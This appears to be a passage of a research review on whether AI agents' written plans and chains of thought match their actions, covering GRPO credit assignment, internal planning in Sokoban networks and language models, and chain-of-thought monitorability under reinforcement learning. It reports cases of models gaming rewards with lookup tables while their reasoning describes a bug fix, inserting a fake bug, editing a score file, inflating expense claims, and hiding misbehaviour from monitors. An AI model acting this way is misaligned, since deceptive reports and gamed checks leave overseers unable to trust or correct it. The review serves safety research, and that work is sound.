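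Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, and attributes the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format. But half of the applicants were Canadian, so guessing alone would score 50%. If the model could determine the answer for a share *k* of applicants and guessed for the rest, it would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which makes *k* about 47% with the original prompt and 63% with the other prompt. The model could apply much of the rule without writing anything, but these tests can't establish whether it could have applied the rest.

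One commenter argued that the model had already decided before it wrote, and then used the text as a convenient cache when it answered. Keeping the old reasoning under a new nationality creates a mismatch that never occurred in training, so the model had no reason to learn to resist it. He expected longer or more varied training to make the model rely on the nationality alone. One of the researchers agreed about the cache but said they wanted to see what the model naturally learned in this setting. Nobody in the exchange ran the longer training.

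The reasoning therefore had a causal role in the trained model, even if it was replaceable. By the definition used for plans, it is a poor example of vestigial text. It is better evidence that text can affect an answer without revealing the rule behind it.

### How training credits every token

Arditi and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Without the terms that limit the size of the update, the change to the model's parameters θ is

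Δθ = η × (1/*N*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *A<sub>i</sub>* Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>i,t</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>*i*,1…*t*−1</sub>)

Here η is the learning rate, *N* is the number of attempts, *x* is the prompt, and *y<sub>i,t</sub>* is token *t* of attempt *i*. The last term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that token more probable. The advantage *A<sub>i</sub>* is the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It has no index *t* because all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). The update therefore raises the probability of every token in an attempt with an above-average reward, including tokens that had no effect on the decision.

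Suppose a model makes four attempts at one Canadian application. In each attempt, it may write a sentence about the applicant's stable job and may approve the application, each with probability 0.5, and the sentence has no effect on the decision. Approval earns 3 points and rejection earns 1, so the average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. If each choice has its own adjustable score, each attempt pushes that score by the advantage times 0.5 when the model makes the choice, and by the advantage times −0.5 when it doesn't.

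| Attempt | Job sentence | Recommendation | Advantage | Push on the sentence | Push on approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Approve | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Approve | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | Reject | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | No | Reject | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | | | | +0.25 | +0.5 |

With a learning rate of 1, the probability of approving rises from 50% to 62%, and that of the useless sentence rises to 56%. The sentence became more likely only because it happened to appear in both approvals. If it had appeared in one approval and one rejection, the updates would have cancelled, as they tend to over thousands of attempts. Uniform credit neither steadily builds up irrelevant text nor removes it.

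Training steadily makes text that correlates with success more likely. Before training, favorable remarks about an applicant probably raised the chance of approval. Training would then have rewarded such remarks for Canadians and penalized them for Americans, and the model could learn to slant its prose by nationality without naming it. This would explain why the text never stated the rule but still conveyed the decision.

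Arditi and colleagues found that, across their rules, training tended to make citations of an attribute more common if they had gone with correct answers beforehand, and less common if they had gone with wrong ones. Biddulph describes a race between explicit reasoning and a shortcut inside the network. Once the shortcut works, explicit reasoning earns no extra reward and stops becoming more common, and whatever text is common at that point stays.

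By the formula, every advantage is zero when all attempts in a group earn the same reward, which is why the text would stop changing. If each of eight attempts is correct with probability 0.995, all eight are correct in 96% of groups, and the model learns nothing more from those groups. Arditi and colleagues also used a small penalty for drifting from the original model, which further favored keeping the original prose.

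### Would a length penalty remove it?

Another commenter doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive if developers penalized length, rewarded only outcomes and tested the model on tasks like those in training. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, but he worried that the model would learn to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. He also thought the model would end up writing no reasoning in the loan task.

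In *side effects of length penalty in rl* (2026), Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a penalty on length. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct one earned 1 − α × σ(*z*), where *z* measures how long the attempt was compared with the other correct attempts, σ maps *z* to between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the most extreme case, the training cut the output to about 15% of its original length.

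They then gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward one answer and looked at the cases where a model switched to that answer. The models trained to be brief were more likely to write that the hint had decided their answer. Under the strongest penalty, about 59% of this increase remained after accounting for length, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The result weakens Biddulph's worry about hidden meaning, but the researchers didn't test whether the models still needed the words they kept, so the commenter's prediction remains open.

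The reasoning also left out a choice that a user would want to know about. When asked to rewrite a file of code, the shortened model often stopped before copying the last, unchanged parts. A judge model couldn't predict this from the reasoning.

### Forty more tasks

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for the same effect in 40 puzzles and other short tasks, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. They cut off the reasoning at each token, forced an answer and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer differed from its probability after the full reasoning. The average difference is the causal importance of the reasoning. A score near 0 means the model would have given much the same answer without the reasoning.

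In the 3-billion-parameter model, the score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer directly. This worked about as well as reasoning on tasks where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and too vague for a verifier to use. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason finished 18 percentage points ahead on average. In one matrix puzzle, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a high-level plan without the intermediate matrices. This is close to a vestigial plan, though the task involved no actions.

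Fine-tuning on 64 worked explanations before reinforcement learning raised the scores substantially. Adding the score to the reward also raised them substantially and kept accuracy about the same.

A model's reasoning can lack a function even before reinforcement learning. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examined a chess model whose "thoughts" are vectors instead of words. Replacing them with random noise hardly changed how often the model made legal moves, either before or after reinforcement learning. A claim that training made a plan lose its function therefore needs a measurement of the plan's effect before that training.

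When a task needs several steps, training can instead give the text a function. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyzes a puzzle in which the model must follow a chain of links to its end, which it can't do in a single step. Outcome rewards teach the model to work through the chain, provided the training data are suitable.

### Why idle text can still help a reader

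Vestigial text can predict an action because the same cues produce both. In the loan task, a reader who doesn't know the rule can hardly guess the recommendation from the finances, but can usually infer it from reasoning that ends by calling repayment likely. A reader who knows the rule already predicts the recommendation correctly 99.5% of the time. That leaves at most about 0.05 bits of uncertainty, so the reasoning can add almost nothing.

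The same text predicts badly when circumstances change. Someone who read the Canadian administrator's approval would expect an American with identical finances to get the loan too. An agent's vestigial plan would have the same weakness. If, in its successful training runs, the agent usually wrote a plan to run the tests and then ran them, the plan would match its actions on familiar tasks but would give no warning if it skipped the tests on an unfamiliar one. Biddulph compares such text to fossils, from which biologists can learn about the past but not about living animals.

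### From one decision to a long task

A model produces each token in a single pass through its network, and a loan decision fits into one pass. A commenter asked Biddulph about a 20-line proof, which doesn't fit into one pass. Biddulph expected vestigial text there too, because a model might be able to do five steps per pass and still write out all 20. An agent's plan could be redundant in the same way if the user's request and the latest tool result are enough to choose each action.

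The clearest example in the comments of text without a function comes from a commenter who trained a model on the simple task of filing expense claims. He rewarded larger claims and penalized any stated plan to lie. The model inflated the numbers while its reasoning showed no intent to lie, and it kept inflating them after he deleted the reasoning. He couldn't construct a task in which the model needed to plan its cheating and also avoided the penalty.

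Earlier text matters more when an agent has to keep track of events. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had two Qwen models move files while background events switched the files between locked and unlocked. Each announcement named the file but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one. With reasoning at each step, the rate was about 2%. Replacing the reasoning with dots of the same length didn't help. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history with one lock changed, the agent acted on the inserted text.

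In runs of eight turns, keeping the old reasoning in the prompt helped little when the agent also reasoned afresh, but in runs of sixteen turns it lowered the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Old notes could also cause errors. In 75 cases where a note correctly called a file unlocked and an event then locked it, an agent that didn't reason afresh moved the file 31 times with its notes and 10 times without them. A plan that later steps can read may therefore influence them even after it has become wrong, whereas a purely vestigial plan would have no influence. But these models had not been trained on the task, so the experiment can't show whether long training would teach the network to do the tracking internally and stop using the notes.

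Even when reasoning steers an action, part of the text may have no effect on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked gpt-oss-20b's preferred move as it reasoned about each step in a grid maze. Giving the model reasoning copied from another decision redirected its move, but its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the text announced a choice, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

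Tests that edit the text can miss its influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared handwritten edits with alternative sentences the model produced, and found that models often ignored or quickly overwrote the handwritten ones. If an agent disregards an edited plan, it may be because the edit looked out of place.

Long tasks also make it harder for training to correct a plan. Suppose one planning sentence raises the success rate from 50% to 52%. With 5,000 attempts that include the sentence and 5,000 that don't, the standard error of the difference is 1 percentage point, so after 10,000 attempts the expected benefit is only two standard errors above zero. Meanwhile, training fully rewards a useless or false plan whenever the rest of the run goes well. *R³L* (2026) assigns credit more narrowly by comparing two attempts that begin the same way and updating the model only from the point where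 they diverge. That would keep a good plan from being penalized for a late mistake, but a plan written before the split would be neither rewarded nor penalized.

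## Planning inside a network: Sokoban agents and a rhyming language model

Useless planning text can survive training when the network has another way of choosing its actions, which may itself involve planning. The clearest evidence of such internal planning comes from networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban and produce no text. Some language models also seem to pick a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. These experiments show that an agent can plan without writing out its plan. A plan it does write may still be accurate, since the text may draw on the same internal plan.

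### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In the usual research version, the grid is 8 by 8 with four boxes and four targets. The player earns 10 points for completing a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

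*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a recurrent network, called DRC, that learns the game from these rewards alone. "Model-free" means the network has no built-in simulator of the game, and nobody programmed it to search through possible moves. MuZero, another game-playing system, uses a learned model of its environment and a search procedure that its designers wrote. Bush, Chung and colleagues report in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that DRC networks still outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

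Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network on 250 million moves. It has three layers of memory, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network updates this memory in three steps called ticks.

Networks of this kind behave as if they plan, but many learned rules of thumb could produce similar behavior. Bush and colleagues therefore count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

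### Reading intended moves from the activations

To look for plans, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. One probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it wouldn't. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. A probe gives each answer *k* the score

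score<sub>*k*</sub> = *w<sub>k</sub>* · *g*

Here *g* is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is a list of 32 weights fitted to 3,000 recorded games. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. The researchers tested the probes on 1,000 other games.

The researchers scored the probes by F1 rather than accuracy, because a probe that always answered "never" would be right about most squares. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For the answer "up", *P* is the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct, and *R* is the share of actual "up" squares that it finds. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the four directions, using the network's second layer. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes that saw only the board.

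| Prediction | Network, one square | Board, one square | Network, 3×3 squares | Board, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the agent's next step onto the square | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Direction of the next box push off the square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |

The network's activations therefore predict the agent's behavior much better than a simple probe that sees only nine squares of the board. A skilled player who studied the whole board would predict better than that probe, so the activations would help such a person less.

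The internal plan shows routes but not when the agent will follow them. When the researchers used probes to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead, the probes did only slightly better than probes given the board as input, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes. Someone reading the plan would know where each box was going but often not which box the agent would push first. A numbered list does state an order, though the agent may not follow it.

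Plans can also change from one tick to the next. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor. Within a few ticks, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues saw the network extend several routes at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They present these cases as suggestive evidence that it evaluates its plans.

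In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out how a Sokoban network plans. Some of its memory channels each represent one direction, and a high value at a square means the agent will push a box there in that direction. The network's weights extend these values from square to square, forward from boxes and backward from goals, and put negative values at obstacles.

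### Editing the activations

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the plan affects the moves, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activations at a square:

*g*′ = *g* + *w<sub>k</sub>*

This raises the square's score for answer *k* (for example, "push right") by the sum of that answer's squared weights.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent had a short and a long route, and 200 in which a box did. Without edits, the network took the short route. They added the "never" weights along that route and a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. The table shows the success rates, with random weights of similar size as a control.

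| Edited layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits worked far more often than the controls, so the internal plan has a causal role. The controls still succeeded about 30% of the time in most settings, and their success rates varied widely between sets of random weights. An edit therefore doesn't always have to be meaningful to push the network off its usual route.

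### Extra computing steps

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. Extra time began to help the network solve more levels early in training, at about the point when the probes could first read its plans well.

The effect was largest in 200 levels designed to make hasty moves fail. In each, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels when it had to move at once and most of them when it had more steps to compute. Editing its plan, for example to include a step into the corridor, could let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, without the extra steps.

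A network can learn on its own to delay solving a puzzle. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. Training encourages this habit because ten wasted steps reduce the reward by only 0.1 points, while solving a level earns 10. An observer who saw only the moves would take the pacing for a mistake. The study also found that the network's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead.

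Sokoban suits this method unusually well because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and the researchers could guess which concepts a planner would need. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a network with a different design and preliminary evidence in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

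### A rhyme chosen before the line

Language models have no grid like Sokoban's where researchers can look for a plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, by training a second network to imitate part of it. The second network has 30 million units, called features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. The researchers traced which features contributed to a given word, then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

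Anthropic researchers asked a language model to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the new line. These features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. The researchers report that they had expected the model to write word by word and find a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Changing these features had an effect only at the line break.

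The researchers then took 25 poems at random and injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the first line ended in "light", and the model had originally followed it with a line ending in "night". After the "green" injection, it instead wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

That line no longer rhymes, which shows how forceful the injection is. The 70% measures how well an implanted word can control the line, and the model may plan less often without intervention. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it studied, either because the model didn't always plan or because the method missed some plans. They also say that their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from those successes.

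Studies of other models suggest that language models differ in whether they plan rhymes ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. Yet when Ma and Rui replaced the activations there, only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. In the other models, the rhyme information at the line break is like a vestigial plan, present but not guiding the output. *What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme across many models. The two results are compatible, because a model may respond to a strong added signal without normally using the weaker one already there.

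*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard for planning, which requires an internal representation to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" is coming. When writing couplets, models often settle on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

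### Which internal content a model can report

A model may also describe its own workings wrongly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. An observer who believed this explanation would still predict the answer correctly. Lindsey and colleagues point out that models learn to explain a procedure and to carry it out in separate ways, so an agent asked for a plan could likewise describe the standard method and then use another.

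In July 2026 a team at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which asks which internal content a model can put into words. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a model's activations make it more likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub>]

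where *h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and *h*<sub>final,*t*′</sub> for those in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The formula measures how a small change in the first affects the second, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. Applying *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> to the activations, followed by the model's usual conversion into words, produces a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, as opposed to what it is about to say in one particular context.

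Only a small part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations supported its reports of what it was thinking of. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they tried to swap its choice for another item. They split the internal representation of each item into a part that the lens can express, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder, which accounted for about 93%. Swapping the first part moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

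The same part also influences what the model does. Given a first line ending in "night", the model planned to end the second with "fight". When the researchers replaced the model's internal "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. When asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a model answered 6 instead of 8 after the researchers replaced its internal "spider" with "ant".

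Other processing bypasses this reportable part. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width although no number appeared in the lens. When asked for the width, it answered 46, and numbers did appear in the lens.

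This suggests that a choice an agent trained end to end has to work out, such as which of two libraries suits a project, probably passes through content that the agent can report. A routine that long training has made automatic may not, and Devstral-small's habit of reproducing a bug first could be one of these routines. The agent's plan might then describe new decisions well but omit its habits, or describe those habits from general knowledge. The team didn't test this on plans, but it warns that a well-practiced harmful behavior could bypass the part of the network that the lens can read.

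The reportable part also has limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any point. A plan for a long job, with many unrelated details, might not fit. The limit isn't strict, because the model can look back at activations from earlier in the text, but it is one reason to expect long tasks to depend more on written notes than writing a couplet does. Consistent with this, suppressing the content the lens picks out hurt the model's math performance much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

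### Comparing internal content with what agents write

The Anthropic team also applied the lens to transcripts from safety tests. In one coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at that point and then "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything suggesting deception. In another test, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system that produced them, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the numbers.

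Someone reading only the text would have learned of the first plan later and might have missed the second. But a list of words is much vaguer than a plan. "Fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read invented search results, where it reflected a correct suspicion about them. A monitor would have to work out from the context whether the word referred to something the model had read or something it was about to do. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the method, and they don't show how often the lens would raise a false alarm.

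Internal content and written text can also match. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the internal content for words such as "fictional" and "scenario", the model wrote that it was being tested in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The written remark had therefore reflected internal content that influenced the model's behavior, even if the remark itself had no effect.

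The team then tried to use this link in training by teaching a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect, without directly training its behavior in those situations. The model behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new internal content largely undid the improvement. At least in this experiment, training what a model would say about its actions changed the actions. The team did not try this with an agent's plans, where success would mean that training the agent to state its intended steps also made it more likely to take them.

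## What reinforcement learning does to the chain of thought

A network can plan internally, so an agent's written plan is useful to an observer only while the text stays readable and keeps matching what the agent does. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards neither property directly. Some models trained this way write unreadable passages, although others rarely or never do. Readable reasoning can also fail to predict behavior, most clearly when training rewards something the prompt didn't ask for. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer single questions, so it is only indirect evidence about agents' plans.

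### Why hard tasks may force a model to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, gives the main reason for optimism. The argument starts from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. A model can feed a late result into an early layer only by writing it as a token and reading that token on the next pass.

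A model with *L* layers can do roughly *L* steps that build on one another before it has to write something down. If it writes *T* tokens, the limit rises to roughly *L* × *T*, so a model with 60 layers could do 60 steps without writing and 60,000 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning. These are upper limits, since one useful step may take several layers. If a task needs a longer chain of steps than the layers allow, the model must use the text as working memory.

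The argument also assumes that people can read this text. Models first learn language from human writing, so by default they use words much as people do. The researchers distinguish between needing to reason in text and merely tending to. An agent comparing six ways to restructure a database may need to write out the comparison, but an agent that announces it will fix a typo is only following a habit, which training could remove.

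Even on hard tasks, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all. The researchers also warn that the text could drift away from ordinary language. Earlier training relied almost entirely on text that people had written or rated, whereas a correct answer now earns the same reward whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning. Even a model that has to write out its reasoning to solve a task doesn't have to write it in English.

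### Reasoning that people can't read

A 2025 test shows that this drift happens. Fourteen models answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Ten were reasoning models: six versions of Claude, plus DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3. The last four all sometimes wrote passages that made little sense, then returned to normal prose for the answer. In one chemistry problem, R1 began with clear sentences and ended in a string of unrelated words from several languages. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a pretrained base with R1, almost never did this, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause. The text tended to be less readable on harder questions and later in the reasoning.

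Researchers then tested whether QwQ needed the unreadable passages. They cut off its reasoning where it became hard to follow and had another copy of the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. That figure probably overstates how much the unreadable text helped, because the cut also removed any clear reasoning that came later.

When QwQ answered each question 100 times, its readable attempts were about as likely to be correct as its unreadable ones, with an average correlation of only 0.061 between readability and correctness. Unreadable text therefore doesn't seem to be a more powerful way of thinking. Some of it may be vestigial, like the useless sentences that can survive when training credits every part of a successful attempt equally. Some may help only by giving the network more passes in which to compute.

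Other cases look more like shorthand or jargon. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training included a penalty on length, drops verbs and abbreviates names late in its reasoning. The abbreviations don't always save tokens, since "Dog" takes one and "Dg" takes two. OpenAI's o3 called the people overseeing it "watchers", which a monitor could learn to interpret, but it also wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim" whose meaning is unclear.

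Researchers disagree about why Claude's reasoning stays readable. Some think Anthropic's training put pressure on the text itself, and that the text would become less readable if training rewarded only outcomes. Anthropic has said that it supervised the chain of thought during reinforcement learning for models before Claude 4.5, and that later models still learned from reasoning the earlier ones had written.

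Others think that Claude started with a readable style and reinforcement learning preserved it. They note that most other developers' models also reason in fairly ordinary English, and that o3 is the exception. But outsiders seldom know whether those developers also trained the reasoning text directly. Such training doesn't reliably make the text clearer, either. The safety training that OpenAI applied to o3's reasoning seems to have increased its repetitive filler.

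If developers made a plan readable by training the text to look good, its readability may be a matter of style and show little about what the model will do. OpenAI accidentally graded the chain of thought while training several models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

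### Does the text become less predictive with more training?

A reader can understand a model's reasoning and still be wrong about what the model will do. OpenAI's 2025 evaluations test for this by giving a second model, the monitor, the chain of thought but not the final answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of these evaluations and describes three types. Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the reasoning reveals the hint's influence. Process evaluations test whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve the task, such as the theorems used. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the reasoning predicts a property of the response, which is closest to testing whether a plan predicts an action.

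A common score for these tests is g-mean², the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity. If the monitor catches 80% of the answers that a hint influenced and clears 90% of the others, the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but no specificity, so it scores 0.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked this score in two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, during reinforcement learning. The training rewarded only correct answers and format. The table shows the change in the score, averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge. The last column shows the change from the best score reached in the first 300 steps.

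| Training problems | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Math | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early and without any reward for it, hence the "free gift" in the title. The early column reports the best of several readings, so its figures are somewhat high, but the pattern resembles what others have seen. According to Xiong and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 evaluation also found early gains, followed by a plateau or decline with extended training. OpenAI released most of its evaluation datasets and the scoring code in April 2026 (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026), so outsiders can now run similar tests on other models.

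The gains depended on the training data more than on how capable the model became. Instruction-following problems, in which the model must satisfy stated constraints, helped most consistently. When Xiong and colleagues added a final stage of such problems, Qwen3-4B's peak score rose from 0.542 to 0.639. Following a plan also means satisfying stated constraints, so this training might help agents keep to their plans, but the experiment didn't involve plans.

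Monitorability was lower when training allowed longer responses or used harder problems. Raising the maximum response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the smaller model's average score from 0.36 to 0.29, although its performance improved slightly. Its score was 0.21 after training on hard math problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones. Agents trained end to end work on long, hard tasks, so these results are a reason for concern, although a small model answering math questions is very different from such agents.

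Scores were also lower on harder questions. The test's design probably explains this apparent conflict with the argument that hard tasks force reasoning into the text. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no steps, even when solving the logic puzzle may take thousands of dependent ones, so the model can copy without writing about it. Copying also helps more when the model can't solve the puzzle. By the same logic, a coding agent's text should be a better guide to how it works out a difficult algorithm than to a quick decision to skip a test.

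Xiong and colleagues examined the models' internals to find what caused the gains. As the monitoring score rose, the models attended more to the prompt and less to the reasoning when producing answers. A model could therefore score well because its reasoning and answer both reflect the prompt, as can happen with vestigial text. To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, this measure rose and fell with the monitoring score on most tasks, but the two matched less consistently for the smaller model.

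Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found a clearer decline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems without hints, then tested it with hints that pointed to wrong answers. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention a hint when it followed one. This agrees with the late decline that Xiong and colleagues saw after training on math alone. The setting with the most evidence of lost faithfulness is therefore training on a narrow set of problems with rewards only for outcomes.

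In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist also describes chain-of-thought monitoring as a major investment for the company that is becoming progressively less effective (Pachocki, 2026).

### When the reward differs from the request

Real training tasks often reward something slightly different from what the user asks for. A coding task may ask for a correct program but reward any program that passes a few tests. Yan and Hewitt (2026) created this mismatch deliberately in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Using identical prompts, they trained one copy of a model on a reward that matched the request and another on a reward that contradicted it. They tested three models on three tasks.

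In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded the model for exceeding it. In the judging task, the model compared two responses that people had rated as equally good, and training rewarded it for preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Claude. In the coding task, training rewarded only programs that passed some of the tests and failed others. The table gives the ranges across the three models. Its monitoring score runs from 0 to 1 and corrects for violations that would have happened anyway.

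| Task | Violations, matching reward | Violations, contradictory reward | Monitoring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Judging | 0% | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | 11–15% | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the violations on average. In the length task, a model could reason mostly about how to stay within the word limit, then contradict that plan by writing three times the permitted number of words. The score was low throughout training, so the reasoning did not start out accurate and then get worse. Training changed the model's behavior, but its reasoning kept describing the request.

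The loan-approval model's reasoning at least indicated its decision, whereas the text in the length task was misleading about what the model would do. This may be because a response can exceed a word limit without the model having decided beforehand to exceed it.

Jia and colleagues found the same omission in code repair, which is closer to an agent's work. The model saw buggy code and some of the tests, and was rewarded for passing those tests. It learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected outputs. Nearly all its programs passed the visible tests, but the pass rate on hidden tests stalled at about 32%. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reasoning almost never mentioned the lookup table and instead described an analysis of the bug, so someone who read it as a plan would have expected a repair.

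Yan and Hewitt's remedy builds on their observation that models mostly reason about what is in the prompt. They collected attempts with high and low rewards and had a language model guess what behavior was being rewarded. They kept the guess that most helped an untrained model earn the reward and put it in the prompts during training. The models began to mention the behavior that was actually rewarded, in one case writing "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitoring scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. Developers don't need to know the reward's flaw in advance, but they need a language model that can recognize it from examples.

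### Rewarding agreement between text and action

Developers can also train a model so that its chain of thought matches its actions. But rewarding the model when a monitor doesn't flag it can teach it to hide misbehavior instead of giving it up.

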